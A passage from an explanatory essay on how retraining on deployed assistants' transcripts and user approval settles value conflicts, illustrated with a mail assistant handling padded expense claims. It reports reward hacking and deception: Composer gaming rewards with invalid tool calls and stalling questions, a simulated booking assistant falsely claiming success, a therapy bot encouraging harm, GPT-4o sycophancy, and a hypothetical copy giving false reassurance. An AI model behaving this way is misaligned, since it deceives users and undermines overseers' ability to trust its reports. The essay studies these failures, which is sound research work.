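Suppose a C copy shows its choice in six turns, because the finance office asks follow-up questions, while an A or B copy shows its choice in only one. If the developer cuts the transcripts into single turns and discards the earlier conversation, 10,000 transcripts yield 6,000 examples of A, 3,000 of B and 6,000 of C. The model then learns a 40/20/40 split, with C as common as A, even though only one copy in ten chose C. Keeping the earlier turns in each example would prevent most of this distortion. The examples would then show that the report had already gone out, so the five extra turns would teach the model how to follow up on a report rather than whether to send one.

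Busy copies have a similar effect. If one C copy with a stored rule handles another 2,000 claims for a large employer, and all of those transcripts enter the pool, the shares move from 60/30/10 to 50/25/25. The developer could limit how many transcripts each copy contributes, but this would discard data.

For an ideal imitator, a long C transcript does not make C more likely than a short one does. The standard loss weighs every token equally, as *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) sets out, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that long responses then dominate a batch. But the choice between A, B and C happens at one point in each transcript, and that point counts once however much text follows. The remaining text teaches the model how to write a report. A real network uses the same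 weights for all of these tokens, so training on a lot of report-writing might still affect the decision, although the loss formula does not imply that it must.

The alternative is to average the loss within each transcript and then across transcripts. This gives every transcript the same total weight, which favours short answers because each of their tokens counts for more. If a typical A answer has 50 tokens, a B answer 100 and a C answer 200, the deciding token in a C answer gets a quarter of the weight of the deciding token in an A answer. The shares of A, B and C become about 77%, 19% and 3%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a numerical example of the same effect, in which each token of a short response has a gradient of 0.25, against 0.14 for a longer one.

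So the most common way of averaging preserves the split in theory, while weighting every transcript equally distorts it. I doubt many developers choose between them with moral disagreements in mind.

### What temperature adds

A trained model's shares also depend on how it runs. Temperature, written τ, changes each probability from *p*ᵢ to

*p*ᵢ^(1/τ) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/τ)

At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results, so 60/30/10 becomes about 78/20/2. As τ approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely option, A. *Transcendence* (2024) compares low-temperature sampling to a majority vote among the experts whose behaviour a model has learned. Such a vote can beat every individual expert when their mistakes differ and the best action has broad support. In the mail example, it would pick the most common resolution, whether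 or not it was the best one.

The weights still encode the 60/30/10 split, and raising the temperature to 1 restores it. But copies running at temperature 0.5 write transcripts that split 78/20/2, and the developer may collect those transcripts to train the next generation.

A low sampling temperature can even make a minority answer more likely than the majority one, because temperature acts on tokens and not on meanings. Suppose the model can begin answer A in five ways, each with a probability of 12%, but can begin B in only one way, at 30%, and C in only one way, at 10%. At temperature zero, the model always chooses B. At 0.5, it chooses A about 42% of the time, B 52% and C 6%. An answer that the deployed copies phrase in many ways is therefore at a disadvantage against one they always phrase the same way.

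Measuring accuracy at temperature zero can also mislead researchers. Barzdukas and colleagues found that their evenly mixed model scored 40% under label A at temperature zero, but 30% in preliminary runs at temperature 1. The lower figure is what an even mixture should give, since it is about half of what the model scored once it always answered as Alice. They attribute the discrepancy to small imbalances that temperature zero magnifies.

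### When the transcripts explain the difference

The central result applies to each context separately. If something in the text predicts which answer a copy gave, an ideal learner will learn that relationship rather than a mixture of answers.

Suppose the workplace fully determines the 60/30/10 split. Copies in law firms always tell the user, copies in audit departments always write to the finance office, and copies elsewhere stay silent. The developer trains one model on transcripts that mention the workplace and another on the same transcripts with those mentions removed.

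| Workplace | Transcripts | Earlier copies | New model, workplace kept | New model, workplace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms | 3,000 | B | B | 60/30/10 |
| Audit departments | 1,000 | C | C | 60/30/10 |
| Elsewhere | 6,000 | A | A | 60/30/10 |

Both models reproduce the overall shares exactly, so a developer who checked only the totals would see no difference between them. But the earlier copies followed a sensible rule, while the second model acts as if it were choosing at random. Its choice matches the earlier copy's in only 46% of cases (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). For example, it reports some law firms' employees to the finance office and stays silent in some audit departments.

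If the next version were sold mainly to law firms, the first model would mostly choose B, while the second would still choose it 30% of the time.

*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) offers a small parallel. The word "may" usually expresses possibility (83% of uses in one corpus), and "must" usually expresses obligation (84%). Models trained on general text to predict the next word used context to tell which sense applied, and tended to follow these frequencies only when the context didn't help. Similarly, the model in the Alice and Bob experiment used a short label to learn when each character refuses. It kept a mixture only for the choice of character, which nothing in the prompt predicted.

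Cues can be missing from a transcript for good reasons. The developer might remove an employer's name when filtering out sensitive data, and the contents of connected apps may never have been recorded in the transcript. If the developer also removes the system prompt, a copy that reported fraud because its operator told it to looks the same as one that reported fraud unprompted.

Keeping the context also carries a risk, because the model can learn the wrong cue. If most of the law firms bought the assistant through one reseller, whose system prompt has a distinctive opening line, that line predicts B nearly as well as the workplace does. The model might then give A to a law firm that uses a different reseller. This mistake would barely affect the training loss, which measures only how well the model predicts the transcripts.

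### Consistent rules and scattered errors

An ideal learner would reproduce a foolish resolution of a disagreement as readily as a wise one. People often hope that real models will do better because errors cancel out while correct answers reinforce one another. Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea with mathematics in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*.

Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed a single false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*. In another, each wrong solution contained a random error. A model's score was the probability it assigned to the correct solution, divided by the total it assigned to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could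 have produced. A model that only matched the frequencies in its training data would score exactly 50%.

The largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, rated the correct solution more likely than the one from the single false rule in 48.8% of problems. The figure is slightly below half because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and it rose to 49.3% on problems where both solutions were the same length. So the models did not favor the truth over a falsehood that was equally common and internally consistent. When the false rule made up 60% of the data, the smallest model rated the false solution more likely in 72% of problems, and at 80% it did so in 90%. These figures exceed the false rule's share of the data because they count only which solution was rated more likely in each problem, much as sampling at temperature zero always picks the likelier option.

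Random errors did worse against the correct solution, which held 59.0% of the probability at 86 million parameters. The more usual test, which compares the correct solution with one particular wrong one, gave 87.4%. Most of that apparent preference is an artefact. If a model with no preference for the correct solution spreads the wrong half of the probability over a dozen possible errors, each error is still less likely than the correct solution. By the stricter first measure, smaller models showed no advantage for the correct solution on the same data.

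In a variant with four different random errors for each correct solution, the correct solution's share was still 36%, compared with the 20% that frequency matching would give. For the mail assistant, this suggests that a consistent minority could gain a little on a majority whose members all do different things. The result gives no reason to think B would gain on A if the copies apply both consistently.

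Krestnikov then varied how predictable the errors were. In the paper's "learnable-selector" condition, one visible digit in the problem determined which of about ten wrong solutions appeared, so the model could learn to anticipate the error. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was 43 to 45%, compared with 54 to 57% when the error was random and about 50% when errors followed a single false rule. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 48 to 49%.

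The results suggest that consistent errors usually survive training, while unpredictable ones lose some of their share. They are weaker evidence that models favour errors they can predict, because the correct solution still beat the particular wrong one that the digit selected, by 65% to 35% in the 474-million-parameter model. The low overall share comes from probability on other wrong solutions, and Krestnikov acknowledges that it may reflect lower confidence in the arithmetic instead of a shift towards the false system. One false rule of a different design also lost share to the correct solution, which reached 55.6%, and the paper has no measured explanation for this.

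Mathematics is an imperfect stand-in for values. A correct solution is supported by every other problem that uses the same rules, but arithmetic can't settle whether a mail assistant should put discretion before candour. Resolutions A, B and C can each be a coherent policy, so the closer analogy is the experiment with a single false rule, where the models matched the frequencies in their training data. Krestnikov's models were also trained from scratch on the contradictory data. A commercial assistant has already been trained on a vast amount of text about fraud, loyalty and office life, and on how to behave. If there are only a few transcripts, that earlier training could affect the result more than the split among them.

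### Averaging weights instead of pooling transcripts

A developer could average the copies more literally by fine-tuning a separate version for each customer and taking the mean of the versions' weights. The separate fine-tuning is necessary because deployed copies all have the same weights. In federated averaging, participants train on their own data and send only the updated weights to a central server, which combines them. Model merging combines the weights of models that have already been trained, usually from a common base.

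Training on pooled transcripts can preserve a disagreement as a mixture. Suppose one version of the model chooses A, B and C with probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and another with (0.01, 0.09, 0.90). Training on equal numbers of transcripts from both gives the ordinary average, (0.455, 0.09, 0.455). Forecasting researchers call this a linear pool, and *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one can sample from it by picking a member of the pool at random and then sampling from that member.

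Averaging the two versions' logits instead is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities for each option, taking the square root and rescaling. The result is about (0.34, 0.32, 0.34), so B rises from 9% to 32% although neither version favours it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this method, the logarithmic pool, gives strong weight to low probabilities. Each version gives the other's favourite a very low probability, which pulls both favourites down, and B gains because neither version rates it that low. If the two versions had started at (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.19, 0.80), B would have become the most likely option, at 52%.

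According to *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), the linear pool *q* minimises the average divergence KL(*p*ᵢ‖*q*) from the members' distributions *p*ᵢ, as does cross-entropy training on their pooled output. The logarithmic pool minimises the average divergence in the opposite direction, KL(*q*‖*p*ᵢ), which heavily penalises giving probability to any answer to which one member assigns almost none.

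Averaging weights gives roughly the same result as averaging logits when fine-tuning has changed the weights only slightly, because a small change in the weights produces a nearly proportional change in the logits. After larger changes the two results may differ, and the experiments support this.

In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 users with opposed tastes. Half preferred elementary explanations and half preferred PhD-level ones, and they also split evenly over humour. A reward model built by federated averaging predicted users' choices 50.4% of the time, and one trained on the pooled data did so 50.5% of the time, both no better than chance.

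The two models were wrong in different ways, however. The averaged model typically scored one response about 2.4 points above the other, which the usual preference formula converts to 92% confidence. The pooled model's gap was about 16 points, or near certainty. An ideal learner would show no gap when tastes are evenly split. One likely reason is that only one user seems to have judged each pair of responses, so the pooled model could memorise the verdict. Real transcripts are similar, because no two padded claims are identical. A model with too much capacity for its data might therefore give a firm but arbitrary answer in each new case, instead of the stable odds the theory predicts.

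With 30 users on the elementary side and 10 on the PhD side, federated averaging moved the model towards the majority. After 200 rounds, the model was right 98% of the time for one majority group and about 10% of the time for one minority group. Doubling the rounds reduced the bias considerably, and Kim and colleagues conclude that unequal groups slow the process but don't stop it.

Experiments on merging finished models do not clearly support the compromise that the logit arithmetic predicts. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, then merged neighbouring versions to reach the balances in between. Merging helped to cover the range, but did not consistently match a model trained directly for the desired balance. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a clearer failure in a simulated running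 task, where interpolating between two control policies trained on different teachers' preferences did not produce an adequate compromise, even though the policies started from the same weights and the teachers differed only mildly. The policies were small control networks, so the result is weak direct evidence about language models.

Other results are more favourable. In *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025), merging a model trained on multiple-choice questions with one trained on free-form answers produced intermediate reasoning styles, and several traits switched from one model's style to the other's near an even blend. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that intermediate blends often score better on combined measures of human preference than either original model. The survey also recommends a method called TIES for merging models with conflicting values.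 For each weight, TIES discards small changes, determines whether the remaining ones mostly raise or mostly lower the weight, then averages those in the dominant direction and drops the rest.

Merging is used commercially. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the company Cohere, describes building a released model by averaging specialist versions. Giving a specialist more weight usually improved the model in that specialist's field, but the losses in other fields were much harder to predict, and the developers had to find a good combination by trial and error.

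*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P, 2026) compared merging with pooled training on a small model that chooses between options and writes no text. Averaging four specialists preserved 52% of the gains each had made in its own skill, and merging them with TIES preserved 64%. Training one model on all the specialists' data preserved 116 to 120%, slightly outdoing the specialists. The skills, such as coping with long inputs and ignoring planted instructions, were compatible, so a single model could learn them all. But no amount of data lets one model both report a padded claim and keep quiet about it, unless something in the context indicates which to do.

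## How user approval selects among competing answers

Imitation training teaches the next model to repeat what the copies did, while preference training and reward training use judgments of what they did, which in deployment often come from users. If users prefer an answer that only 30% of copies gave, it can become the most common answer after a single round of training. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the training combines the judgments of users who disagree, and on what those users could see when they approved the answer.

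### How preference training counts votes

Preference training usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that all judges share the same scores and so treats any disagreement between them as noise. That assumption fails if some mailbox owners want discretion and others want to hear about every padded claim.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to data with hidden context ranks the responses by Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the training data, such as who the judge is. Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the options, and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it.

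Suppose 55% of users rank silence first, then telling the user, then writing to the finance office (A, B, C). The other 45% rank them B, C, A. For every 100 users, the points are:

| Answer | From the 55 | From the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay silent | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B, tell the user | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C, report to finance | 0 | 45 | 45 |

A is the first choice of a majority and would beat either rival by 55 to 45 in a head-to-head vote. B still wins by 145 points to 110, because nobody ranks it last.

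This happens because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equal its actual one. A wins 55% of its comparisons, B wins 72.5% (45% against A and all of them against C), and C wins 22.5%. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so B must score highest, followed by A and then C. B scores about half a point higher than A, so the model predicts that 63% of users prefer B to A, when only 45% do. Collecting more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

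The theorem assumes unlimited data, a scoring function that can take any shape, and pairs drawn evenly from all the options. Deployment data probably violates the last condition. If the developer draws pairs from what the copies wrote, and 60% of them chose A, 30% B and 10% C, then two-thirds of the pairs with different answers compare A with B, and a ninth compare B with C. The same fitting rule then gives A and B equal scores. Without any C transcripts, A would win. So the number of copies that choose C can determine whether A or B wins, even though no user ranks C first.

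Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% claimed to rank B last, the totals would be 110 for A, 100 for C and 90 for B, and A would win. Few people press a feedback button to manipulate the totals, though an organised group could.

Comparisons also leave out how much each answer matters to a user. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little time, but the minority may lose their way of paying for college. They also prove that when there is hidden context, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit. In the mail case, an owner whose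 firm is losing serious money to fraud counts the same as one who finds the alerts mildly annoying.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes preference training as a voting rule that developers adopt even when they mean to stay neutral. The rule often has to settle disagreements. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models that Meta built for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one test, three annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging. The best reward model of its type predicted 71% of the unanimous verdicts, but only 60% of verdicts picked at random from the three, barely above its 59% before training. Carelessness must explain some of that gap, but people also find different things engaging.

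Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when two values conflict. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into doing harm, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful reply higher 52% of the time. The figure was 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements and 25% for one trained on both.

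They propose predicting a range of scores for each reply, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. With one version of this method, ranking replies by the bottom of the range instead of the middle cut the figure from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. For the padded claim, that rule would favour B, the only answer that neither group ranks last. The rule is cautious and would also count against any answer that a small group of users strongly dislikes.

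### From scores to shares

With nothing to hold it back, reward training would end in a model that gives the top-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the old model, and the training maximises

average *r* − β × KL(new‖old)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. The quantity *r* − β ln(new share/old share) must then be the same for every answer, which gives

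new share ∝ old share × e^(*r*/β)

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its analysis on the same solution, although its β is the inverse of the β used here. Suppose users' approval of the three resolutions is 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C, and the developer uses those figures as the reward.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
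| β = 2 | 54.5% | 36.8% | 8.6% |
| β = 1 | 48.5% | 44.2% | 7.3% |
| β = 0.5 | 35.8% | 59.4% | 4.9% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | under 0.1% |

With β at 0.5, the 60/30/10 split becomes about 36/59/5, and another round from there would shift it further. B overtakes A once β falls below about 0.87. Users hold the same opinions in every row, so the developer's choice of β determines whether those opinions change the model's answers slightly or leave it with only one.

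An answer's new share still depends on its old one. If no copy ever gives an answer, its share is zero and stays zero whatever the reward. The formula therefore can't produce a compromise, such as a line in the weekly summary, unless some copies already give it, however much users would have liked it.

Approval also shifts a behaviour more when the copies are more evenly divided on it. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a behaviour's share is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its share before training. That factor is 0.25 when half the copies behave one way and about 0.01 when only 1% do, so for the same reward gap under a strong penalty, approval moves the evenly split behaviour about 25 times as far. Users' reactions can therefore settle value conflicts most quickly where the copies are divided.

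A resolution's average approval can also mislead when the penalty is weak. Suppose nine-tenths of C reports get no approval, while the other tenth are so well written that every user approves. The average is still 0.1, but at β = 0.1, C finishes with about 20% of the copies instead of almost none, and nearly all of those are the well-written kind. Shapira and colleagues also warn that a few very high-scoring responses can reverse the direction expected from the averages.

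Some developers sample several answers from the model and train on only the highest-scoring one. If B scores highest of the three competing answers, four samples from the 60/30/10 split include B 76% of the time, so the kept answers split about 24/76/0. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny lead in B's score has the same effect as a huge one.

All these figures describe the ideal optimum. Actual training runs at best approximate it, and they use scores from an imperfect reward model.

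### When approval measures persuasiveness

An approval of 0.8 for B could mean that telling the user was the right decision, or that the copies that chose B write pleasant messages. Approval becomes a worse guide to quality when the user cannot check the answer or enjoys being agreed with.

Suppose that a sixth of the silent copies, or 10% of all copies, add a remark that they have checked the month's claims and found nothing unusual. The remark is false, but the users haven't seen the claims and give it an approval of 0.9. With β at 0.5 and the other figures as before, the share of copies giving this false reassurance grows from 10% to 20% in one round, and the share that stay silent without adding it falls from 50% to 25%.

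Selection by user approval can spread persuasive wording even if no copy intends to deceive anyone. Some copies happen to write a comforting sentence, users who can't check it approve, and retraining makes the sentence more common. If users could check the claims, the same procedure would probably make false ones rarer.

Agreement spreads in a similar way. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. Training increases it when agreeable answers are overrepresented among high-scoring ones, an imbalance they attribute to judges who favour agreement. In their experiments, reward models scored agreement above correction on a considerable share of prompts, and the size of the gap predicted whether training made the model more or less sycophantic. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to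 stop sycophancy from rising.

The developer has to know which beliefs are false to apply that penalty. An arithmetic error can be checked, but a user who tells the assistant that staff expenses are none of its business is stating a preference about priorities. A copy that then stays silent about expenses may be flattering the user or obeying a legitimate instruction, and the developer cannot tell which from the definition of sycophancy.

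### Simulated users in 2024

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested where such selection could lead, when there was still little public evidence from real products. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

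In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was telling them that the booking had succeeded, or trying to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. They gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, and it learned to do so.

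They then made only 2% of the therapy users respond to manipulation in this way. The model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with everyone else. The other 98% did not prevent this because the reward formula applies to each context separately. If the text of a conversation shows that a user is easily led, that user's approval shapes the model's answers in similar conversations and has little effect elsewhere.

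When the transcripts leave out differences between users, known as hidden context, training merges their preferences into one ranking, which disadvantages a minority. A developer can reduce this problem by adding more information about users to the transcripts, but this risks training the model to give each group whatever answers that group approves of, including reassurance for users who want it.

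Williams and colleagues tried several remedies, with disappointing results. Mixing in standard safety data did little to improve the therapy chatbot's behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training material, though it raised the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the assistant then steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to spot. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration after training, and showed none for the version that targeted 2% of users.

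The experiments used small models and no real users. In one of the four settings, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, users take harmful advice and are happy with the result. The experiments are best read as evidence of what this selection can do when feedback rewards harm, not of how often real feedback rewards it.

### Hearts and thumbs from real users

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used as a training signal the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers built a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot on this reward and rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the heart reward a different weight in each version.

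| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained most heavily on hearts therefore started saying goodbye to users who had not finished, sometimes turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

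Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users went on to give. But the model seemed poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals because users seldom put a heart on a refusal.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

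Giving user ratings even a modest weight can change which answer scores highest if the primary reward favored the other answer by only a small margin. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer at 0.6 and an agreeable one at 0.5, while user ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher overall only if user ratings make up less than a sixth of the total weight.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it launched the update based on the users' reactions. The rollout ran from April 24 to 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version.

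OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the same update included changes to memory and fresher training data. The company also calls its diagnosis an early assessment. The episode fits, in a milder form, the pattern that Williams and colleagues produced with simulated users, but it was not a controlled test of that pattern.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Weighting long-term satisfaction would help more with bad advice that users come to regret than with false reassurance that nobody ever discovers.

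### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a coding tool with its own model, Composer. In a blog post, the company describes training Composer on its users' reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Plushcap (2026), an index of company blogs, lists the post under March 2026.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor retrains its Composer model. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and converts users' behaviour, such as whether they keep the code Composer wrote, into rewards. It then updates all the weights, tests for regressions, and deploys the result if the tests go well. The cycle is fast so that the feedback concerns the same model that the training is about to change, or very nearly the same one. With older feedback, training is more likely to keep reinforcing a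 behaviour after it has stopped helping.

In randomised comparisons between versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, but they can add up because the company can repeat the process several times a day.

The loop also produced two exploits. In one, Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls. Composer has to call tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. A discarded example could never earn a negative reward, so Composer made invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

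In the second exploit, Composer began putting off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so code it never wrote could not count against it. Nothing in the reward discouraged these delays, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed through its monitoring and changed the reward function.

Deciding how often to ask questions is close to a value conflict, because questions take up the user's time but reduce the risk of doing something unwanted. Composer began to ask more questions than its developers wanted, while Meta's heart-trained chatbots asked half as many as before. Neither change is much evidence of how often an assistant should ask, because in each case the behaviour followed the details of the reward.

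The mail assistant could go wrong in the same way. If its reward counts only the actions that users object to, a copy that does nothing about a padded claim avoids any penalty, just as a copy that writes no code does. Retraining would then teach copies to stay silent even with users who would have wanted to know.

### Whether real users expose the exploits

Cursor argues that live training makes it harder for a model to get away with cheating. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the simulation contradicts that score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done. If the reward captures what they want, raising it must produce a better model, so "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report".

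Meta's character models offer some support. The reward model trained on user traffic rated the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. When real users tried the new version, the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%, and Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted the first reward model. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. They used two user signals, continued conversations and thumbs-up reactions, only to select examples for imitation, and they describe how to use them effectively in reinforcement learning as an open question.

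The goodbyes suggest the opposite. Real users in a live test responded to that exploit with more hearts, and researchers identified it as an exploit by reading the replies. Cursor likewise credits its monitoring, not user complaints, for catching the clarifying questions. That makes sense, since Composer was asking them when an edit might have annoyed the user.

Simulations do not always hide exploits, either. In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor warned that this training had made the model more prone to reward hacking, and said its automated monitoring tools had found and diagnosed the problems. This supports Cursor's claim that simulated tasks encourage cheating, but it also shows that a developer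 can catch cheating without real users by inspecting what the model does.

For code, the argument is partly right. Users usually notice broken code, often within the hour in which Cursor normally receives its feedback, and the person inconvenienced is the one giving the feedback. None of this holds for a padded expense claim. If a copy stays silent, the owner of the mailbox sees nothing to complain about, and the loss may not appear until an audit months later. If a copy wrongly reports an honest employee, the employee is harmed but has no feedback button. And if the mailbox belongs to the person who padded the claim, that person approves of the copy's silence because it hides the padding.

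Cursor expects longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a finished result. That would help with the delay, but not when users want different things, since one user's complaint about an alert counts as a vote against B even if another user would have voted for it. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. These would separate some of the conflicting votes, though each version would learn whatever its organisation approves of.

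A bug report also needs some standard of correct behaviour. Cursor could call the extra questions a fault because it had already decided, from its own judgement about good coding help, that Composer should ask when a request is ambiguous. Users' reactions had been pulling Composer away from that standard. No comparable agreement exists on whether an assistant should put discretion before candour. Without one, a developer who saw more of the mail copies staying silent couldn't tell from approval figures whether this was an exploit or what its customers wanted.

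### Learning from the user's next message

A thumbs-down indicates that something was wrong, and the user often explains what in the next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to train on these messages without ratings or a reward model.

The method uses the model as its own critic. After the user has replied, the software shows the model the original request again, this time with the user's later message included. It then computes how probable each token of the original answer would have been with that knowledge. The training signal for a token is

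ln(probability with the later message / probability without it)

Training makes tokens with a positive value more probable and tokens with a negative value less probable. For example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only one word. Given the complaint, the extra words look unlikely, so training makes them less probable.

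In the mail case, suppose a copy had a 60% chance of staying silent about the claim and did so, and the user later writes that it should have mentioned it. If the chance of silence falls to 5% with that message in the model's context, the signal is ln(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5. Suppose another copy had a 30% chance of telling the user, did so, and got the reply "good, always tell me". If that reply raises the chance to 90%, the signal is about +1.1.

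Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this on 14,000 real conversations in which users had reacted to the answers. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of general answer quality and from 83.9 to 85.0 on an instruction-following test. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller and the model's score on hard maths and coding prompts fell slightly.

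The contrast with imitation was much larger. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the same selected conversations lowered its answer-quality score from 37.9 to 18.9, while training it on the users' follow-up messages raised the score to 46.1. Weaker models had written many of those answers, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, so imitation taught the model to repeat what people had complained about.

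The method also adapts quickly. In one test, a simulated user preferred short, casual answers for 250 exchanges and then wanted the opposite, and the model reversed its style. When the researchers introduced three compatible preferences one after another, the model kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. Neither test covered users who want opposite things at the same time. If half the users ask for alerts about padded claims and half ask not to get them, their messages push the same weights in opposite directions unless something in the earlier context distinguishes the two groups.

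Follow-up messages share a weakness with hearts and thumbs, because users can only react to what they know. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-ups may reward evasive or misleading answers, and that the method does not distinguish harmless signals from hostile ones. When the next message is unrelated, the training signal is close to zero but occasionally slightly positive, especially for tokens the model was uncertain about. A silent copy's user will usually move on to another subject, and the model is uncertain when choosing between A, B and C, so the method might, if anything, make silence a little more common.

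Cursor used a related technique for Composer 2.5. The training software inserts a short hint where the model could have done better, then trains the model to behave without the hint as it would have behaved with it. For example, after Composer tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools. The correction comes from the developer's hint instead of the user's reaction, so the technique can correct mistakes that no user noticed. To correct the padded claim this way, somebody at the company would first have to decide what the hint should say.

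## How a few transcripts can change behaviour they do not mention

Training on one kind of transcript can change behaviour that does not appear in those transcripts, because the same weights produce all of a model's answers. The formulas for imitation and approval omit this effect because they treat each conflict separately. They imply that the new model's handling of padded claims depends only on transcripts about padded claims, and that a resolution found in 1% of those transcripts matters very little.

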